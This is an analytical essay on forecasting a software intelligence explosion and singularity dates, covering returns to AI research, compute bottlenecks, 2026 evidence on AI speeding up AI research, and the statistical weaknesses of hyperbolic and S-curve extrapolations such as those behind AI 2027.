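| Round | Work, relative to round 1 | AI researchers if r = 1.5 | Length if r = 1.5 | AI researchers if r = 0.7 | Length if r = 0.7 |
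|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 8.5 months | 1.6 | 14.8 months |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 months | 2.6 | 18.2 months |
| 4 | 8 | 22.6 | 4.2 months | 4.3 | 22.4 months |

If r is 1.5, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each round is shorter than the last. Software is 64 times as efficient after 31 months, and all the rounds together take about 3.4 years. If r is 0.7, the work grows faster than the workforce, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Software then needs more than five and a half years to become seven times as efficient. If r is exactly 1, every round takes a year and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky's halving series has the same dividing line, since the work per doubling has to grow by less than a factor of two.

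If r is only slightly above 1, the explosion takes a long time. At 1.2 the rounds add up to nearly eight years, and at 1.1 to about fifteen, close to Kurzweil's interval. Someone can therefore believe in the feedback process and still expect a long wait. If each improvement came into use at once, the totals would be shorter, and an r of 1.1 would give ten years.

The starting speed matters too. If AIs do ten times as much research as the people they replace, the first round takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Even with r at 0.7, the rounds would then take nearly four years to lengthen to a year again, and by that time software would be about 200 times as efficient. Outside observers might find the first year hard to distinguish from a real explosion.

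### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. If efficiency triples while research effort triples, r is 1. Eth and Davidson used such estimates in their 2025 paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that these estimates leave a substantial chance that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But they considered the data weak and the underlying model misspecified, and they expected experiments to settle more than further analysis of historical data.

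Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the process with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. Their most likely outcome is therefore much faster than present progress but considerably slower than Vinge's transition.

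Their simulation also needs a ceiling beyond which software can't become more efficient. To estimate it, they asked people how, and by how much, software might become more efficient than the human brain. In a reply to readers, the author responsible called these limits especially speculative, so the simulation's percentages look more exact than the evidence behind them. He also accepted as fair the criticism that the range should be much wider, which would make a very dramatic explosion more likely.

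The number of researchers can also grow faster than their usefulness. Some steps of research have to wait for others, so a hundred AI researchers can't necessarily do in a day what one does in a hundred days. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI on this problem, which could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research. In the hyperbolic law, the exponent for software would be

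b = λ(1 − 1/r)

where λ is the percentage by which research speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent. With r at 1.5, b is a third if λ is 1 and a sixth if λ is 0.5. Growth accelerates in both cases, but with the same starting growth rate the wait is twice as long in the second.

### Computing power for experiments

The main objection to a fast software explosion is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. Better software can multiply the number of researchers within weeks without adding any chips, and experiments already use most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs.

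How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which in this case measures how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If the two are equally important at the start and only the researchers multiply, total research effort rises as follows:

| Growth in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
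| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort, so the explosion ends almost immediately. When σ is 1, effort keeps growing, but only with the square root of the number of researchers. An explosion then requires r to be above 2, which is much harder to meet than the usual condition.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated it from how each company's mix of researchers and computing power changed as the relative prices of the two changed. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, with σ above 1. Their second model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which makes each full-scale experiment more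 expensive. In that model, researchers and computing power are complements, with σ below 1.

The choice between these models depends on whether useful experiments have to be large. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, a fixed stock of chips can support many experiments. More efficient software would also reduce the computing each one needs, which weakens the bottleneck further. But some ideas work only at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that a handful of changes that help large models more than small ones may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. It also argues that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion more likely. Which of these two effects is larger is hard to say.

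Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the bottleneck with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T stays at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody builds more chips. The paper also suggests a more hopeful reading of the same history. Companies have been increasing computing power so quickly that they may have looked mainly for algorithms that suit large models. AI researchers short of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on large models, though nobody knows how many exist.

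Computing power won't stay fixed in practice. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth would help little during a software explosion lasting a few months, but over several years it would ease the bottleneck considerably. The limited supply of chips is therefore a better argument against Vinge's timetable than against an explosion that takes five or ten years.

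### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether feedback from AI to AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. It would if

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. Each additional point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

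Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Anthropic engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. The researchers conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

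The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests, because the threshold depends on how fast software has improved. In one estimate that the paper lists but doesn't use, efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough.

A different correction lowers the estimate instead, because the engineers were estimating the effect on their own work, and research also needs computing power. If researchers account for a third of the total effort, roughly their share of the cost of training models in one estimate, a fourfold gain for them raises total effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3 per cent a point, well below either threshold. The engineers probably overestimated their gain as well.

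An average over 16 points also doesn't show any recent acceleration. Anthropic's surveys, which aren't strictly comparable, show a rise from 1.25-fold to fourfold. If that rise came over the last eight points, each point raised the multiplier by about 16 per cent, or about 5 per cent after the same labour-share correction. The feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself when the paper came out, but one or two more years of growth like this could change that.

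Two of the researchers who wrote the paper were more cautious in a July note for METR (2026) than in the paper's abstract. They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said the most uncertain link was how much better models speed up research. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

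Much of the evidence on that link comes from the AI companies themselves:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' estimates of their productivity gain | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which the model beat people | 64 per cent, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models | Anthropic |
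| Share of research computing used for AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR |
| AI agents' improvements to an already optimised training program | Small | METR |

The largest numbers measure activity, and writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. OpenAI's figure measures only how much more it uses AI for coding. The result on research decisions in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more relevant, because choosing what to try next is the work people were expected to keep longest. An outside group would need to repeat that result before it could count as strong evidence.

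METR's independent test gave a less impressive result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March version, which was already fast. Spending $10,000 on human work would have increased the speed by about 4 per cent. The models have made only small contributions so far, though the estimate for people is very uncertain.

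Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples, or easy improvements, and leaves the high ones to people. Such an agent makes a burst of progress on each new problem and then little more. Repeated bursts can look like steady acceleration as long as there are new problems to give it. A better model can find harder improvements, so the question is whether each generation finds enough of them to help build the next one faster.

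A similar limit applies inside one AI system. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving that process further adds almost nothing. AI agents may make such improvements most often on tasks where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and least often on new designs that take a large training run to test.

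The METR estimate that persuaded the AI Futures forecasters put progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier speed. This doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself, because AI could double a company's speed once and never increase it further. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each new model to add another speed-up. Naam's data on real tasks at OpenAI suggest that later speed-ups may be harder to get, though the data cover only a few months.

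### From software to the physical economy

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI research, from "broad" ones, useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. An explosion might therefore bring great advances in mathematics and software while progress in work that is hard to check remains slow. Narrow gains could also lead to broad ones, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples.

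Even broadly superhuman software would need machines, energy and customers. In an explosion that runs through the economy, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop is slower than the software one because it includes construction. Forethought expects explosions that depend on chip technology or chip production to start more gradually than a software-only one, though they could eventually become very fast.

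At the current growth of 3.3-fold a year, the stock of AI chips would take almost six years to grow a thousandfold. Kurzweil's 2005 book puts a billionfold rise in computing between parity with human brains and the singularity. At the same rate, that rise would take about 17 years, close to the 16 he allows. But this pace depends on rising spending. If computation per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, it would rise only a thousandfold in 17 years, and spending would have to rise a millionfold to supply the rest. No economy could pay for that without explosive growth. Kurzweil's timeline is therefore plausible only if AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips, or if software gains make up for most of the missing hardware.

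People can also slow the physical part. *The Economist* reported that local opposition ended at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Adoption is slow even where the technology exists. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives published this year, nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may be poor judges of what superhuman AI would do to their firms, but firms that take years to reorganise around present AI may also take years to adapt to better AI.

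This lag affects the two main dates differently. Vinge's singularity begins when a superhuman intelligence exists, so a data centre full of superhuman researchers would count even if factories and hospitals had not changed. Kurzweil's later definition requires people to connect their brains to computers, which would take devices, clinical trials, and surgery or something like it. Software that improved itself in a month could design the device sooner, but testing its safety in patients would still take time.

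### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies could estimate r much better than outsiders can. They would need to publish how much computing power each new model took to train, since public estimates for models released after 2024 are unreliable. They would also need to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. If efficiency is growing much faster than research effort, r is well above 1 and a short interval becomes more likely. But r is lower than the historical figures suggest if AI has caused a jump in effort without a jump in efficiency.

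The best test of the computing bottleneck would be an experiment that gave research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, extra AI researchers could make up for scarce chips and the interval could be short. If doubling the researchers would add almost nothing, the growth of the chip supply would limit how fast research could go.

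A randomised trial could also compare the output of researchers given a new model with that of researchers given its predecessor. If total research rose by 15 per cent or more for each index point, and kept doing so over several models, that would be strong evidence that an explosion had begun. If the gain per point shrank as models improved, even a large increase in productivity would probably level off.

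The key indicator for the physical economy is how long the world's stock of AI chips takes to double, now about seven months. If AI software improved explosively while this doubling time stayed the same, that would fit a singularity by Vinge's definition but a wait of many years for one by Kurzweil's. If the doubling time fell well below seven months after AI took over chip design, without a matching rise in spending, even Kurzweil's sixteen years would start to look too long.

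## Why extrapolated curves break down near the transition

Measurements like these can date a singularity only if the trends behind them last until it arrives, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. Most make the date less precise, but one, if correct, means the singularity may never happen.

### What an infinite value means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a hyperbola fitted to world output has to fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. That alone does not show how large output will get before the curve fails.

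Roodman takes an infinity as a sign that a model is no longer accurate because it omits a factor that was once negligible but has become important. One such factor is the time people take to adopt inventions. His equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly.

His example of an economy that grows fourfold in one generation, ninefold in the next and 49-fold in the third shows how much delay matters. Labour, capital, skills and technology all have the same level, x. Output is x², and in each generation every input rises by the amount of output. If investment takes effect at once, this becomes

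dx/dt = x²

with time measured in generations. Starting from 1, x becomes infinite after exactly one generation, or about 25 years. In Roodman's version investment takes effect only at the end of each generation, so output after 25 years is just 4 times its original level. It reaches 3.3 million times that level after 100 years, but it never becomes infinite.

With a delay of 2.5 years, output is 38 times its original level after 25 years, about 3,400 times after 32.5 years and nearly 160,000 times after 35 years. A short delay therefore keeps output finite but postpones explosive growth by less than ten years. Slow adoption is a serious objection only if the delays are long compared with the time until explosive growth would otherwise begin.

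Resource shortages could change the outcome much more. Roodman ran a simulation with natural resources that sunlight slowly replenished and production used up. The growing stock of resources brought the explosion in output forward by a thousand years, but the explosion then exhausted the stock and output collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people might switch to cleaner energy or otherwise change their behaviour, which his model does not allow. Because output in this simulation accelerates and then falls, he concludes that predictions of infinite output are not a good enough reason to dismiss every model with accelerating growth.

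Johansen and Sornette treat the date when the curve reaches infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when water freezes. They argue that real systems never reach infinity, so the change starts before that date. Population growth peaked in about 1970, some 80 years before their date of 2052. That gap is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied, and they suggest that the transition has already begun.

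This is a reasonable account of the past, but it is hard to test as a forecast because an economic explosion and a long slowdown would both be changes of regime. Population growth, for example, slowed down, and population fell behind von Foerster's curve decades before its 2026 date. Since output cannot be infinite, the date at which a curve reaches infinity should not be used as the date of an explosion. The curve could still be used to estimate when growth will pass a finite threshold, such as 30 per cent a year, provided that it holds until then.

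### How poorly the data fix a date

In principle, a hyperbolic forecast should become more accurate as its date approaches. The time remaining is 1/(b·g), so a 10 per cent error in b changes it by about 10 per cent, which is three years when the event is 30 years away and six months when it is five years away. However, neglected factors are also most likely to matter in the last few years.

World output has not shown this improvement so far. Fitting Roodman's model only to the data up to a given year produces these dates:

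| Data up to | Wait from that year | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 89 years | 2029 |
| 1950 | 95 years | 2045 |
| 1960 | 60 years | 2020 |
| 1970 | 40 years | 2010 |
| 1980 | 34 years | 2014 |
| 1990 | 32 years | 2022 |
| 2000 | 31 years | 2031 |
| 2010 | 28 years | 2038 |
| 2019 | 28 years | 2047 |

Fast growth after 1950 moved the model's projected date for the explosion 35 years earlier, and slower growth after 1970 moved it 37 years later. Four of the nine projected dates have already passed, and five of the eight earlier projections fall outside the range of 2031 to 2063 that Roodman gives with the full data. All nine dates fall between 2010 and 2047, so the model seems better at predicting the century than the decade. Even that is less certain because the projected date moved nine years later between 2010 and 2019, leaving the explosion no closer.

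A fit can also produce a very exact date from very little evidence. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from 2026, Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and got 18 July 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. The measures were scores on a language-model exam called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Each curve had the form

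y = k/(t_s − t) + c

where t_s is the date of the singularity and k and c adjust the curve to the data. When t_s is far away, the curve is almost a straight line. If a measure is rising in a straight line, the fit therefore keeps improving as t_s moves later, and the best date is simply the latest one that the search allows.

Only one of the five measures, the count of papers, produced a finite best-fit date. Without it, the estimate moved to the edge of the search range. After a reader found mistakes in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date did not change, because the exam scores had never affected it. Pedersen concludes that people's excitement about AI is accelerating while AI improves at a constant rate.

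Even the paper count is weaker evidence than it seems. The test can detect that the data curve away from a straight line, but it can't tell whether the curve is hyperbolic or exponential, so it would also give a finite best date for exponential growth. Matching the curvature of Pedersen's hyperbola to that of an exponential with continuous growth rate g puts t_s about 2/g years after the middle of the data. If the number of papers grew by 50 per cent a year indefinitely, with no singularity, the fit would still put one about five years after the midpoint.

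The same question led to a dispute about METR's time horizons in 2025. After METR measured GPT-5, one analyst reported that a hyperbola fitted the horizons better than an exponential. The formula was

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q

where H is the horizon, t₁ is the blow-up date, A sets the scale and q is 1/b. With q at 1, the horizon became infinite in November 2025. With q at 2 it did so in May 2026, and with q at 3 in November 2026.

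A second analyst then found that the comparison was unfair because the first had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to logarithms gives a 20 per cent error the same weight on a ten-second horizon as on a two-hour one, so it fits the longest horizons less closely. But the comparison measured errors in the horizons themselves, where the longest ones matter most. On that measure, the total error was 1.29 for the exponential and 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Fitting the exponential to the horizons themselves cut its error to 0.11. The hyperbola also did worse when both fits used logarithms, and the first analyst accepted the correction.

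The original results already showed signs of this. The hyperbola's error fell as q rose to about 40, and a hyperbola with such a large q is almost an exponential. Each extra unit of q also moved the blow-up date about six and a half months later, so the better fit at a q of 40 would put it two decades later, in about 2046.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four types of curve to METR's results for individual tasks and found that all four did equally well. The exponential curve reaches a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95 per cent probability. The quadratic curve, which accelerates, reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032.

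### The curve in AI 2027

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym criticised the forecast behind *AI 2027* for relying on a curve that the data could not support. The post, by titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrates on an assumption to which each forecaster gave a weight of roughly 40 per cent. On this assumption, the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

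t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months

As n rises, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and t approaches 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months whether it started at 15 minutes, as in the forecast, or at a nanosecond.

Every hyperbolic law has this property, so it is not a programming mistake. A 10 per cent cut per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.15. But the forecast date hardly depends on how far AI still has to go. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of six working weeks, and another thought it needed ten working years, which is 80 times as long. The two targets are less than eight months apart on this curve, compared with more than two years on an exponential with the same 4.5-month doubling time.

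The result depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. With a 5 per cent reduction, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and with 20 per cent, after 22.5. The original model included no uncertainty about this number, though Lifland added some in a later version.

An infinite horizon is possible, unlike infinite output. An AI that completed more than half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite 50 per cent horizon, even though its abilities were finite. The forecasters admitted that the horizon might never become infinite, because people succeed less often on longer tasks and AI's success rate may also keep falling with length.

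METR's results did little to narrow the forecasts. Two accelerating curves fitted by titotal matched them almost equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other had a horizon of a few months. Six curves based on different assumptions put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The earliest dates have since proved wrong, because they required an 80 per cent horizon of at least six working weeks by mid-2026, and METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

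A graph published with *AI 2027* caused further confusion. Lifland confirmed that its curve did not come from the forecasting model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, had compared new AI models with that curve and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast. But a match with this curve does little to support the forecasting model, whose median curves had a different shape.

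Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. They first wrote that the criticism would not move their median much, then changed this to say it might. They also asked which better model people should use. That is a fair question, because people making plans need some idea of how likely the early dates are, but the lack of a better model does not make theirs accurate. titotal recommends plans that would work under very different timelines.

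The two sides disagree less about the data than this exchange suggests. One of the forecast's authors wrote in a reply on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a forum thread, that they had included the accelerating curve mainly for conceptual reasons and that the evidence did little to distinguish it from an exponential. Critics should therefore address those reasons, such as the claim that someone who can do a month's work needs few extra skills to do a year's.

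### An S-curve that has not bent yet

A logistic curve looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. With a ceiling of K, its level after t years is

y = K/(1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
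| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 14,078 |

After six years the lower S-curve is only 6 per cent below the exponential. In year ten, when it has reached half its ceiling and is about to slow down, it is one doubling behind. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, spans two doublings, so a forecaster could not detect such a bend from that model alone.

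Nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. The forecast behind *AI 2027* extended an S-curve for RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, to estimate when AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. It assumed a ceiling of 2 and reported that other ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But as titotal points out, all of these are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, it chose one that AI had nearly reached already, which titotal did not believe either.

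Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and estimated that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They wrote that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. Their S-curve had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but they warned that the two fits had minimised different kinds of error. The same problem made the comparison with a hyperbola unreliable.

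Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the paper's simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the bend. METR originally gave GPT-5, released two months after the supposed bend, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out.

The paper's second model is harder to refute. It multiplies an S-curve for the basic abilities of language models by another for reasoning, which companies began to train directly in 2024. The first curve bends in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered bends can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's picture of successive technologies, but Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that the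 next breakthrough will arrive in time.

Alexander replies to this kind of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential must eventually flatten but says this is no reason to expect it to flatten now. His examples are energy forecasters who kept expecting solar power to level off while it grew, United Nations forecasts that kept expecting birth rates to stabilise while they fell, and the paper by Ge and colleagues. Because he chose cases where the forecasters were wrong, they show that people can predict a flattening too early, but not how often they do. He also cites airspeed records, which did stop rising, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

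He thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand what drives the trend. Someone who knows how quickly a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will peak. Without such knowledge, he suggests assuming that a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted t years, a simple form of this rule gives the chance that it lasts at least s more as

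t/(t + s)

If we date the AI trend from 2019, t is about 7 years, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The same formula gives it about a 27 per cent chance of lasting until 2045.

The rule's result depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The faster growth in horizons since 2024 had lasted only about two years by 2026, so the rule gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending within another two. The rule also leaves out known constraints, such as that companies cannot keep increasing spending on reinforcement learning faster than their total budgets. Alexander's reply works well against the claim that progress must stop soon because all exponentials do, but less well against an argument about a particular limit, such as money or data.

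### Yardsticks that run out

The test itself may also cause a plateau. Exam scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they have to flatten even if AI keeps improving at the same speed. Time horizons have no such limit, but measuring longer ones requires longer tasks. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable, and its longest tasks take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026 and that adding much longer tasks looks difficult.

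A time horizon of 16 hours would have to double seven more times to reach a working year. That would take a little over two years at four months per doubling, or nearly four years at METR's slowest rate of 196 days. Time-horizon measurements can't yet show which pace is right for that range, though forecasts based on coding uplift or revenue don't depend on METR's tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal steps in the horizon represent equal progress. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time people need. Difficulty generally rises with task length, but it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

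The same thing could happen with longer tasks, which would affect forecasts of the singularity's date. If year-long tasks were hardly more difficult than week-long ones, steady progress would make the horizon shoot up, and forecasters might mistake this for an explosion. If difficulty rose unusually fast, the horizon would stall while AI kept improving. But the overall trend holds up well on the existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian plotted an estimate of ability instead of the horizon and got a chart almost identical to METR's original, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

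By comparison, mistakes in fitting have had little effect. In March, METR corrected one that had made growth look slightly too fast, but the correction was at most about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month at the recent pace.

The meaning of a very long horizon is less clear. In *Time horizon limitations* (2026), METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which a system works back and forth with a person, so it cannot answer this from its data.

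Economic output could also become a less useful measure. Roodman suggests that if AI did the accounting a century from now, it might count the welfare of artificial minds, which could greatly outnumber people. Output would then jump partly because its definition had changed.

These problems make a forecast harder to check in the years when checking would be most useful, and they leave more room for disagreement about whether the singularity has already happened. They don't make a singularity later or less likely.

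### Predicting up to the event but not past it

Vinge held that people cannot predict what happens once greater-than-human intelligence exists. They can still predict when somebody will create it, because the causes all come earlier. Forecasters can study hardware, software and research spending with ordinary methods as long as people do most of the work.

Vinge's limit counts against dates for later events. To get from human-level machines in 2029 to a singularity in 2045, Kurzweil extends the trend in the price of computing through sixteen years in which machines more capable than people could be designing the chips. He can reply that computing kept improving through five successive technologies, but people designed all five, so that record is weak evidence about what superhuman designers would do. If Vinge is right, the 2045 forecast is much less secure than the 2029 one and depends more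 on Kurzweil's faith in the trend.

The same applies to the last part of Roodman's curve. If AI causes the acceleration, growth of 30 per cent a year in 2041 would probably mean that AI was already doing much of the world's research. An equation fitted to twelve thousand years of human economies would then be a poor guide to the six years remaining before 2047.

The boundary is blurred because AI already does part of AI research. METR estimates that AI has doubled the pace of this work at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A milestone that would take two more years at the old pace would take one year at double the pace, about 18 months at 1.3 times and 8 months at three times. This adds ten months of uncertainty, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters, but the calculation assumes that forecasters know how much work is left, which they don't.

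People's reactions also add uncertainty, which may grow as the transition approaches. A convincing forecast of superintelligence in 2028 could lead governments to delay it, which would make the forecast wrong. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. Its dates are therefore useful for deciding whether to slow AI development, but they are not predictions of what will happen if governments do.

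### Delay, or no event at all

When growth departs from a hyperbola near the end, it can delay the blow-up by much more than it can bring it forward. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year with b at 1 would become infinite after 33 years, and its first three doublings would take 29 of them. If growth then outpaces the curve, the blow-up can come at most four years early, but if growth falls behind, the delay could last for decades or centuries. A forecaster who trusts a hyperbola should therefore put the median later than the blow-up date and leave much more room for late dates than for early ones. The exception is if something outside the curve starts driving growth long before those three doublings are complete, as AI might for world output.

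A ceiling is the only one of these problems that could rule out every date. If AI levels off below the ability to improve itself, or growth levels off below a forecaster's chosen threshold, the event never happens, however accurate the early data were. A ceiling well above the threshold hardly affects the date. In the table of S-curves, a quantity with a ceiling of 100,000 passes 900 at almost the same time as the exponential, one with a ceiling of 1,000 passes 900 more than three years later, and one with a ceiling of 800 never reaches it.
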